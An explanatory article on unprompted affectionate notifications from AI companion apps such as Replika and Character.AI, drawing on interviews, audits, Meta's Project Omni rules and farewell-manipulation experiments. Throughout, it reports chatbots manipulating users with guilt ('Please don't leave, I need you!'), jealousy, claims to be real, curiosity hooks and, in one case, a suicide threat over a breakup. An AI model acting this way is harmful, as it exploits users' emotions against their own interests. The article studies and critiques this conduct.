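# Unprompted "I miss you" messages from AI companion apps

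## What the messages are and how they are sent

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant in a continuing relationship. Some of these chatbots message users unprompted, often in affectionate or worried terms. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI chatbots. One, a 21-year-old woman who used Character.AI, said that while she was visiting her human boyfriend's city, the chatbot sent notifications to her phone, including "Hey, where are you?" She gave the wording from memory and did not join the diary part of the study, in which most of the others provided screenshots.

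That was an unprompted message, meaning one that the chatbot or its operator sends when the user has not just written anything. It came as a push notification, an alert that an app shows on a phone while the app is closed. Companies have long used such alerts to bring back users who have stopped using a product, which is called re-engagement, and so to limit churn, the loss of users who give the product up for good. Dating services did this before companion chatbots were common. Chen and Hiniker cite teasers like "someone likes you", a practice that led to a permanent order against Match Group from the US Federal Trade Commission.

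Critics call the chatbot version a dark pattern, or deceptive pattern, meaning a design that steers users towards what serves the company and against their own interests or intentions. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps, uses a definition that does not depend on the designer's intent, so a critic need not prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone. Chen and Hiniker propose a narrower term, the relationship-based deceptive pattern, for designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. Unprompted contact is also beginning to appear in legal definitions. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), New York law counts a system as a companion only if, among other things, it asks emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user.

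### Goodbye, absence and return

A chatbot can appeal to a user's feelings when the user leaves, while they are away, or when they come back. A farewell reply is the chatbot's response to a goodbye. The best-known experiments in this area, reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), concern only farewell replies. A return greeting appears when the user reopens the app. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study logged back in to Replika several years after leaving, and the companion told her "I've missed you."

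Apps send "I miss you" notifications while the user is away. A notification has to reach someone who is doing something else and start a session that would otherwise not have happened. A farewell reply reaches someone who is already in the conversation, and at that moment it can only delay their exit. A return greeting reaches someone who has already decided to come back. Notifications are also much easier to overlook than either of these. Results about farewell replies therefore can't be assumed to apply to notifications, which might work less well because people swipe them away, or cause more trouble because they arrive at work or in bed.

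### From trigger to reply

The simplest rule for when to send a message would count the hours since the user last opened the app. A more selective rule would also check how much the user had written before going quiet. Meta's rules, which press reports have made public, are of the selective kind and are set out below. For dedicated companion apps, the trigger mostly has to be inferred from how the app behaves. Rauh and colleagues left each of five apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message. They concluded that all five pushed users to come back regularly, through daily rewards, expressions of worry after an absence, or notifications. This is consistent with a timer, but the researchers used new accounts and could not see the code.

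The text of the message can come from a fixed template or from the language model that runs the chat. "Hey, where are you?" would suit any absent user, so nobody could tell from the wording alone which of the two produced it. A personal message requires stored information about the user. Rijo describes the usual product as a language model wrapped in a persona definition, a memory store and a set of human-like cues. The operator presumably produces a check-in by giving the model the persona, a few stored facts about the user and an instruction to open a conversation. Replika documents its use of past conversations on its help page, where it tells users that the chatbot will "remember what you talked about and keep the conversation going".

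In a design of this kind, the model produces text only when a program calls it. The model does not need to run between a chat on Tuesday and a notification on Thursday, so the message "I've been thinking about you" may not correspond to any process that happened in between. Replika also has a diary where users can read what their character "did" and "thought" while they were away.

The message may appear as a push notification, a new message in the app's chat, or both. Meta designed its follow-ups for Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, where people also hear from their friends. Linky lets users talk to other humans as well as AI characters, and Rauh and colleagues found it unclear which of the two a notification came from. The cases described here involve only phone alerts and in-app messages, not email.

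The least visible part of the process is what happens after a message is sent. An operator can ordinarily log whether the user tapped the alert, how soon, whether they replied, how long they stayed and whether they bought anything that day. It can also send two wordings to two random groups and keep the one that brings more people back. This is standard practice for consumer apps, so companion apps very likely do it too, though this is an inference. It matters for the charge of manipulation because a company that selects wordings by return rate could end up with guilt-inducing ones without anyone intending it.

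### Project Omni, a case with known rules

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train chatbots to message users first. The chatbots were characters that people build without programming in Meta's AI Studio. Alignerr called the work Project Omni. In the guidelines' main example, a film-loving character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers recommendations for a movie night.

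Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, whose article BusinessGhana republished. A character could follow up only within 14 days after the user started a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the character would send no more.

Suppose a user called Nadia opens a chat with the Maestro on 1 March, types one line and leaves. She has sent only one message, so the character is not allowed to contact her. On 12 March she returns, writes five messages about film scores and stops. She has now sent six messages within the 14 days, so the character may send a follow-up until 15 March. If it sends one on 14 March and she doesn't answer, it sends no more. If she answers, an ordinary chat resumes, and it is unclear whether her reply makes her eligible for another follow-up later.

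The press accounts differ on when the five messages must be sent, which affects how long Nadia stays eligible. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025), the messages must fall within a rolling 14-day window. Nadia's burst on 12 March would then keep her eligible until the 26th, eleven days longer. The limit also seems to apply to each character separately, so a user who had chatted with six of them could receive six follow-ups, unless Meta had an overall cap that it did not mention.

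The contractors, freelancers at Alignerr, mostly did quality control. They used an internal Meta tool called SRT to simulate and rate the messages, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, and checked that each was friendly, relevant and within the rules. Under one rule, characters had to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them. Accordingly, the Maestro does not say in its message that it missed the user. Omni is good evidence of how a large company sends unprompted messages, but much weaker evidence about affectionate ones.

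Meta and its contractor, Alignerr, gave different but compatible descriptions of the feature's purpose, and only Alignerr mentioned a business result. A Meta spokesperson said the feature lets people "continue exploring topics of interest" and have more meaningful conversations. Alignerr wrote in its guidelines that the project would provide value for users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

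It is unclear whether the feature ever went beyond testing. Meta declined to tell Business Insider which parts were already public, and it has since restricted its AI characters. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company cut off teenagers' access in January 2026. According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, under-18s can now chat only with the general assistant, Meta AI. On 10 August 2026, Meta added a notice to its 2024 announcement of AI Studio saying that people can no longer create or edit characters, but that existing characters and chats stay active and move to newer models. The notice does not mention follow-up messages, so it is unclear whether the remaining characters send them.

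### What users can switch off

Replika users can turn on notifications in the app's settings, after which messages arrive "throughout the day". The company describes them as "gentle reminders or invitations to talk". It also tells users that they can choose when they want to hear from their Replika, but the steps it lists only cover turning notifications on or off, not scheduling them. The page with those steps gives no daily maximum and no rule for stopping when the user doesn't answer.

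Character.AI appears to have no comparable public page on notifications. TechCrunch wrote in 2025 that Character.AI's chatbots, like Replika's, could start conversations, and the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study received such messages. Any settings the app has now may not last, because the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is selling its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). An investment firm's vehicle made an opening bid of $10 million for the consumer app and its user data, with an auction due on 1 December, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The data include users' chat logs, which an operator could use to write personal check-ins.

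Other services vary. In 2024, before the reports about Omni, an Instagram help page told users of AI characters that they could mute future messages from a given character. For the chatbot Pi, *Why am I not getting notifications—or getting too many?* directs users to the phone's own settings, which can silence any app. At the extreme, Rauh and colleagues received dozens of notifications a day from Linky, most of them sexually suggestive, and had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for turning notifications on. The auditors list notifications that are on by default among the "bad default" settings they found, but don't say which of the five apps had them.

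### Why companies send them, and when a check-in is welcome

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, as De Freitas and colleagues note, and all three depend on people coming back. Rijo cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of users in the category subscribe. The rest bring in money only if they open the app and see advertisements or buy something. Subscribers are worth more, but they are likely to cancel if they lose interest. Notifications cost almost nothing to send, so companies have an incentive to use them to bring users back. The incentive is limited because generative models are expensive to run, and a returning user who never pays and sees no advertisements costs the company money.

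Advertising connects these messages to Meta's revenue more directly than the forecast that several reports on Omni gave as Meta's motive. Meta forecast $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, and up to $1.4 trillion by 2035. TechCrunch pointed out that much of that money, perhaps most, was to come from companies hosting Meta's Llama models, which has little to do with whether users reply to a chatbot. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the advertisements and recommendations people see, with no way to opt out (Fortune, 2025). If the same applies to AI Studio characters, a revived chat helps Meta choose advertisements even when none appear in the chat.

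Some users may still welcome check-ins. A person who has told a chatbot about a job interview may be glad to be asked about it the next evening, and some people with few others to talk to may value being asked how they are. Replika similarly says that some users like to start the day with a chat and others prefer to wind down with one at night. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who used the app Maoxiang suspected that her companion's occasional messages "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but she also thought that he might be the one who needed company.

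Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the success of Meta's messages would depend on their quality, frequency and relevancy. Those are sensible tests of whether a message will annoy people, but only frequency helps much in distinguishing a useful message from one that pressures the user. A message that makes the user feel guilty can still be well written and highly relevant, and stored memories make it more relevant.

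Consent and content seem more useful for judging these messages. A reminder that the user asked for, at an hour the user picked, is hard to call manipulative. A message that arrives by default, or that the app rewarded the user for allowing, is harder to defend. Content matters because a question like "How did the interview go?" is about the user's life, and the user can ignore it without anyone seeming to suffer. "I miss you, where are you?" presents a supposed hurt that the user can repair only by opening the app. It also matters whether the messages stop when the user ignores them, because stopping in effect treats silence as a refusal and respects it.

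Judged this way, Omni as reported does well on content and on stopping but less well on consent, because users became eligible for follow-ups by chatting, without asking for them. Engadget thought this was getting close to a "user consent gray area". Linky does badly on nearly every count. Replika lets users turn its messages on or off but promises no limit, so much depends on what the messages contain.

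## What users report

Chen and Hiniker studied how AI partners talk to young adults, and unprompted messages came up in some of the answers. They recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and wrote directly to people who had posted about their AI relationships. The 16 participants came from seven countries, about half were women, and all had begun the relationship between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship. Six of the 16 had formed it with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek rather than with a companion app.

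Each participant gave an interview of about an hour. Thirteen then searched their chat histories for key moments, such as a bedtime conversation, and shared screenshots. One of the 13 offered a complete history.

The researchers sorted what they heard and read into three themes:

- **Manufacturing intimacy.** Chatbots pushed the relationship to a more serious stage, took the user's side in almost everything and claimed to be real.
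- **Fostering co-dependency.** They professed needs of their own, promised to be there at any hour and kept asking questions that invited another reply.
- **Violating relational boundaries.** They acted jealous, started arguments and turned conversations sexual after the user had objected. In the worst case, a character threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it.

### Three cases from the interviews

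The woman who was asked where she was in a Character.AI notification while visiting her boyfriend also remembered one that read "why are you with a person and not me right now?" and another that read "I could be better." The jealous messages had started in the chat. The chatbot had objected when she mentioned a boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend", which it responded to slightly better. If she remembered the wording correctly, the notifications drew on what she had told the chatbot and are unlikely to have come from a fixed template. She "wasn't a very big fan" of the messages, but she was still in the relationship when the researchers spoke to her.

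The Maoxiang user, who was 20, had been with her companion for more than a year. Despite her suspicion of the platform, she gave a reason to reply. She thought a chatbot's sense of time comes almost entirely from its conversations with the user, so it can feel "alive" only while she is writing to it. This is close to how the software works, but it counts against her reason for replying, because nothing is running between messages that could feel ignored. She already had practice reassuring this companion. After she said good morning, it would repeatedly ask whether she really loved it.

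The third case is the return greeting from Replika. The woman who received it had deleted the app after an exam because she no longer needed its support, although its reply to her goodbye made her wonder whether to keep it. She logged back in years later to look up her old chats for the study, so the greeting did not prompt her return.

### Earlier reports about Replika

Replika was sending unprompted messages years before these interviews. In *Replika, the AI mental health app*, Box (2019) describes chatting with the bot for a day, closing the app and finding four messages a week later. On 3 March it asked to discuss "something you've told me earlier", without specifying what. On 4 March it asked about her day, on 6 March it wished her a great one, and on 10 March it added a heart and said it was there to talk. The gaps between messages were one, two and four days, which would fit a schedule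 that sends messages less often when the user doesn't reply, but four messages are too few to establish one. None mentioned missing her. Box compared the bot to a bad Tinder match and left the messages unread.

*What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025), a Nature feature reprinted in Scientific American, describes a study of nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and her colleagues found that many users praised the app for making them feel less alone. But many also found it unsettling when the app told them it was lonely and missed them, and some felt guilty that they couldn't give it the attention it seemed to want. The feature doesn't say whether these messages came as notifications or during chats.

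Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika to see what it was like, says she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" two minutes after downloading the app, before she had formed any relationship with the bot. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions match the level of intimacy the user shows, and this message went far beyond it.

### Users who want to hear from their companion

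Some people complain instead that the app doesn't message them first. In an undated review on AlternativeTo, a site for comparing software, a Replika user calls the app "a one-way street" because the user always has to start the conversation, and would like the AI to check in once in a while. Replika does offer such messages, so the reviewer may have had notifications turned off or written before the feature worked as it does now. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI romance, includes a post comparing Replika with another app, Paradot. The poster writes that Paradot's avatar starts a chat when the user opens the app, while Replika's doesn't react.

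The Reddit post is about what happens after the user opens the app, so only the AlternativeTo reviewer is asking for the app to message first. A question about the user's day, like the one Box received, would satisfy that request.

Replika users describe companionship as one of the app's main benefits. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020) found it in app reviews and in written answers from users, along with emotional support, information and help thinking through a situation. People who value an app for company have reason to be pleased when it messages them first.

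### Why a message can work on someone who knows it is automated

AI companions seem to affect users emotionally even when those users know they are talking to software. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of its users. Many were grieving, and those she talked to understood that they had lost a chatbot. She summed up their view for Scientific American as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". The Maoxiang user's companion recommended a restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented, but said it made her feel less lonely.

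An "I miss you" message puts pressure on the user because the chatbot claims a need that only she can meet. If she ignores it, she has let someone down in the story that she and the chatbot have been telling. She can feel this pressure without believing the need is real. A slight suspicion that it is, or ordinary politeness, may be enough to make her reply when replying takes only a few seconds.

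*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* also warns that some chatbots appear to depend on the user coming back every day to check on them, which can leave people feeling obliged to tend to them constantly. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that such pleas worked. When one young man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would one day "stop talking to me altogether". He immediately asked what was making it worry. However, this happened during a conversation, not through a notification.

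The appeal of these messages probably depends on how much of a relationship the user already has with the companion. Box had none and felt nothing. People who are already attached should be more responsive, but they are also the most likely to come back without a message. A company that sees a user return an hour after an alert therefore can't tell, without a comparison group, whether the alert was the reason. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), an analysis of 318 posts by teenagers about Character.AI, found 15 that described quitting and then returning, and five from people who kept thinking about the app or its characters after they had stopped. None of the study's categories for signs of addiction concerns notifications.

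### When an appeal becomes a deceptive pattern

Chen and Hiniker define a relationship-based deceptive pattern as one that gets users to act in the product's interests instead of their own. They trace the idea to designs older than generative AI, such as confirmshaming, in which a dialog box implies that the user's choice is a disappointment, and on-screen characters that pressure the user to do something. They chose "relationship-based" over "social" or "anthropomorphic" to reflect what is at stake, since close relationships are among the best predictors of long-term wellbeing.

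An "I miss you" notification appeals to the user's impulse to look after a relationship. It is harder to show that users who respond act against their own interests, since they may open the app and have a pleasant evening. The study's clearest link between relationship pressure and spending comes from arguments with the companion. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her free daily messages, so she then had to pay. Nobody in the study reported paying because of a notification.

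The researchers also conclude that companies design these systems to retain users, which goes further than their evidence. They studied what chatbots wrote and what users remembered, and had no access to design documents or staff. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The jealousy in the Character.AI notifications could also have come from a character description. Some of the authorship therefore belongs to users, but the company still bears responsibility because it decides whether such characters can send alerts.

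### How much the accounts can support

A sample of 16 people can show that an experience occurs and what it is like, but not how common it is, and these participants were not typical users. Some had posted publicly about their relationships, and Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that such "power users" may have different experiences from casual users. Stigma may have kept others from taking part. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. The former Replika user and the Character.AI user shared none, so both accounts rely on memory.

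App reviews cover more people, but *User Experiences of Social Support* notes that reviewers are self-selected, their age and length of use are unknown, and some reviews may be fake. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps they audited, written between April 2025 and April 2026. For each behaviour they studied, they read only the 20 reviews that a text-matching program ranked closest to a description of it. This is a sensible way to find out whether users notice a behaviour, but not to estimate how many do.

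None of the accounts above describes a person who had stopped using an app, received an "I miss you" notification and came back because of it. Box ignored her messages, and the Character.AI and Maoxiang users had never left. The reports are good evidence that these messages can annoy people and fair evidence that a bot's professed loneliness can make them feel guilty, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the messages bring users back.

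### Attachment and addiction

Critics often say that companion apps make people dependent. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats "pseudosocial companions" as one form of addiction, alongside escapist roleplay and endless information-seeking. A research summary from Harvard calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" and cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

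*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of whether the evidence justifies terms such as "attachment" and "addiction". Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed. Under their strict definitions, someone who is attached wants to stay close to a figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated from it. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. The reviewers found personally meaningful connections, but no study that demonstrated full attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

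The disagreement is partly about how strongly closeness to a chatbot indicates attachment. In one of the 12 studies, 90% of student Replika users reported moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That resembles turning to an attachment figure when distressed, which is one of the four signs of attachment, but the percentage doesn't measure the other three. Feeling closer to Replika than to one's friends is also consistent with attachment but doesn't establish it.

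Other reviews support the caution. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, five of which used addiction frameworks to examine something closer to attachment. The study of teenagers' posts has a related weakness. Its researchers selected posts about overreliance and sorted them under six predefined components of addiction, so their method could hardly have shown that addiction was the wrong description.

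Still, the review by Impram and colleagues reports only that the claim is unproven, not that it is false. It is a narrative review of a small and admittedly incomplete set of studies, and the team had to verify its sources again because the original search records were lost. The teenagers' posts also describe real trouble, whatever it is called. In 40 of the 318 posts, the writer put Character.AI ahead of everything else, which is close to the crowding-out that the reviewers count as a sign of problematic use.

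Trials that assign people to use a companion should eventually provide more evidence, but results so far are mixed. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, told Scientific American in 2025 that early data from her three-week trial with new users showed no sign of dependency and some gain in self-esteem. A later randomised trial that Chen and Hiniker cite found that, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from human ones.

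Attachment may not be quite the right question for "I miss you" messages. Attachment theory concerns whether the user suffers when separated from the companion, whereas in these messages the companion claims to be suffering and asks the user to relieve it. A person could feel guilty about that, as some of the Replika users on Reddit did, without being attached or addicted. The review therefore weakens the claim that such messages feed an addiction, but not the narrower complaint that they use guilt to bring people back.

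## Experiments on emotional appeals by companion bots

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested replies to users who were saying goodbye, not messages to users who had already left. The latest full version of the Harvard Business School working paper dates from October 2025. The abstract for De Freitas's August 2026 talk, printed in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds one finding about curiosity but no new figures.

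The researchers studied goodbyes because they clearly signal that the user wants to leave. To see how often people say goodbye, they searched old chat logs for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer sets of logs. The share passed half in the longest conversations. Overall, though, most people leave without saying goodbye, so an app can reach them with a notification but not with a reply to a farewell.

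### The audit of six apps

The researchers first checked what commercial apps do. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to such goodbyes from each of six apps, and two of the authors sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives examples from the paper:

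- **Premature exit.** The chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?").
- **Fear of missing out.** It hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie it has just taken.
- **Emotional neglect.** It implies that being left hurts it ("Please don't leave, I need you!").
- **Emotional pressure to respond.** It presses the user with questions ("Why? Are you going somewhere?").
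- **Ignoring the user's intent to exit.** It carries on as if nobody had said goodbye.
- **Physical or coercive restraint.** It writes as though the user needed its permission to leave, for example by grabbing the user's arm.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The paper's headline rate of 37.4% is the average of the first five. Including Flourish would lower it to 31% (374 of 1,200 replies). Leaving Flourish out is defensible, since it was chosen as a contrast and expected to behave well. But the abstract gives the 37% alongside "1,200 real farewells", a total that includes Flourish. It also calls the farewells real, although GPT-4o played the user in all of them.

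Emotional neglect is the tactic closest to "I miss you". It made up 21% of the manipulative replies (79 messages) and followed about 8% of all farewells in the five apps. Premature exit was the most common tactic, at 34% of the manipulative replies.

On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so the rates for those apps partly depend on which characters people like. Every conversation was new and short. The researchers take this as a sign that the tactics are default behaviour. That seems right, but the study doesn't show what a companion writes to someone who has talked to it for a year. The researchers also don't know whether developers asked for such replies or the models learned them in training.

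In a more drastic goodbye, Rauh and colleagues told each of their five apps that they would unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi begged them to stay and said it "would miss you deeply". Replika asked why they wanted to cancel. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly guilt-inducing message and then walked away, and Paradot sent a picture with no text. With one message per app, the test shows only that such pleas occur.

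### What people did after the goodbye

For the main experiment, the researchers built a chatbot, Jessie, on GPT-4. They paid 1,161 adults $3 each to chat with it for 15 minutes and then send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time, but the researchers didn't tell them about it beforehand.

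The table gives the averages for each reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which other people rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
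| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the number of messages sent after the curiosity hook, the last reply in the table. That number was 3.60, nearly 16 times the neutral group's 0.23. The 14× evidently refers to the increase, which is between 14 and 15 times the neutral group's figure.

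The multiple can be this large because the baseline is so small. An average of 0.23 messages means that at least 77 of every 100 people in the neutral group wrote nothing more, as expected after a polite goodbye. A group averaging just one message per person would score more than four times the baseline. In absolute terms, the hook added 82 seconds and a little over three messages, while the needy reply ("I need you!") added 26 seconds and less than one message.

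Part of the hook's advantage may also come from leaving the conversation open. Jessie announced one more thing and then waited, so a participant had to write something like "Sure what is it?" to hear it. The neutral goodbye left nothing to answer. The experiment had no group that received a neutral question, such as "Before you go, what was that film called?", which would have shown how much of the effect comes from emotion and how much from the open conversation.

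### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and interested in continuing for pleasure they had felt when Jessie replied. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes from a change in a measured feeling. Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five appeals, but not why they stayed longer, which fits a quick retort better than a renewed conversation. Guilt and interest in continuing for pleasure did not help explain any of the effects.

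The needy reply, by contrast, seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would say next, which shortened their stay. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings, which participants reported from memory.

The team also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. After the needy reply, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and 2% showed curiosity. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". When the chatbot asked another whether it mattered at all, the person answered, "You have been more than enough". Much of the extra engagement after the needy reply therefore probably came from people saying goodbye again.

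### Chat length and the wish to quit

In the next experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes and then received the neutral goodbye or the hook. The hook worked equally well after short and long chats. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the tactics work even after five minutes and that "No one should feel like they're immune to this." But the hook was the only tactic the researchers tested after five minutes. They acknowledge that tactics based on guilt might grow stronger after much longer or more intimate conversations.

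The last experiment measured how the replies might harm the company. Its 1,137 participants imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona, instead of chatting with one, and read a goodbye followed by one of the replies. The needy reply did worse than all the others except the one in which the bot grabbed the user's arm. The intention to quit was 46 after the neutral reply and 70 after the needy one. After the hook it was 43, not statistically different from neutral. The needy reply also raised people's intention to speak badly of the app from 35 to 62, and their sense that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 31.

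Participants in this experiment had no account or companion of their own, so their ratings may predict little about what attached users do. A score of 46 after a bland "Okay. That's all for now" also suggests many participants were not keen on the app to begin with. Still, the gap between the needy reply and the hook is large, and it is consistent with the hostile replies Jessie received.

In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by hooks. In his data, however, participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, although this didn't make them want to quit. The one new finding in the 2026 abstract is that curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so noticing the tactic seems to offer some protection.

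### What carries over to "I miss you" messages

The needy reply most resembles an "I miss you" notification, because in both the chatbot claims to suffer when the user is away. Of the five appeals, it kept people around for the shortest time, by a small margin, and put them off the second most. If affectionate notifications had the same effects, they would be a poor way for a company to keep its customers. But Jessie's users differed from the people who receive these notifications, in ways that could make the notifications either more or less effective.

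The participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, so "I exist solely for you, remember?" was an odd thing to read. It may be much less odd coming from a companion of two years. The researchers doubted that guilt would matter in such a short acquaintance, since it usually depends on closeness. The experiment probably understates the effect of a needy message on people like the Replika users on Reddit who felt guilty about neglecting their companion.

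A longer trial gives some support to this. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warmer or colder in fixed steps. Users of the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. The warmer versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points to 4 over the same period.

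The growing sadness would give a needy message something to exploit that Jessie lacked. But attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the most intense version was less appealing, so a very clingy message could still put regular users off. Kirk and colleagues also found that letting the model draw on earlier chats made no difference to how much people liked it, which gives some reason to doubt that a personal detail makes a notification much more persuasive. The participants came back because the study required it, so the trial can't show whether a message would have brought them back.

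The setting probably biases the farewell results the other way, since Jessie's users already had the chat open. The effect of payment is harder to judge, because some participants may have felt that answering Jessie was part of the job, while others may have wanted to finish and collect their $3.

Real messages can also mix tactics. Replika's message to Claire Boine followed "I miss you" with the offer of a selfie, combining a needy appeal with a hook very like the one in the audit. If the farewell results apply here at all, the selfie would account for most of the message's effect.

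### The missing trial of notifications

No companion company appears to have disclosed a test comparing affectionate notifications with neutral ones, and there seem to be no academic experiments on the question. The closest evidence comes from a small workplace study and a language app.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion bot they built to start conversations on the messaging service Slack. They ran it for about a month with nine colleagues. Every three minutes, a program drafted a possible message for each user, and a second call to a language model either approved the draft or held it back. Of 57,038 drafts, 441 went out. Users answered 22% of these within an hour, compared with 73% of Lita's ordinary replies.

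This gap is unsurprising, since ordinary replies reach people who are already talking. The study didn't compare affectionate and neutral wording, and its users were not attached to Lita. Six of the nine described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet.

The language app Duolingo has tested message wording on a far larger scale, though its practice reminders don't come from a supposed partner. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the company analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found that some templates worked much better than others. It then trained an algorithm to choose each learner's reminder by how likely it was to lead to a lesson, which makes this a documented case of a company selecting messages by whether people come back. Duolingo has published the data, including the template used and whether the user responded within two hours.

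A trial of companion messages would face two problems that Duolingo's engineers met when testing reminders. Many learners do a lesson whatever message they get, so the team compared reminders only among similar learners. New wording also worked better at first, but the effect faded, so a companion trial lasting a few days could overstate how well an affectionate message works.

A trial to settle the question would take adults who already use a companion app, have agreed to notifications and have been away for, say, three days. It would assign each of them at random to one of four groups for two months:

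- no message
- a neutral message, such as "Your chat is here when you want it"
- an affectionate message, such as "I miss you"
- a curiosity hook, such as "I have something to tell you"

The messages would have the same timing, length and sender. The group without messages would show how many people return anyway. The trial should record whether users open the app within a day, how much they use it over the two months, what they spend, and whether they turn off notifications or delete the app. It should also ask those who came back whether they felt guilty and were glad they returned. Their answers would help show whether the messages are what Chen and Hiniker call relationship-based deceptive patterns.

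If 10% of absent users returned within a day of a neutral message and 12% within a day of an affectionate one, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company behind a popular app could easily find that many. Outside researchers would need a company's cooperation, or would have to build their own companion and let people use it for weeks before testing the messages.

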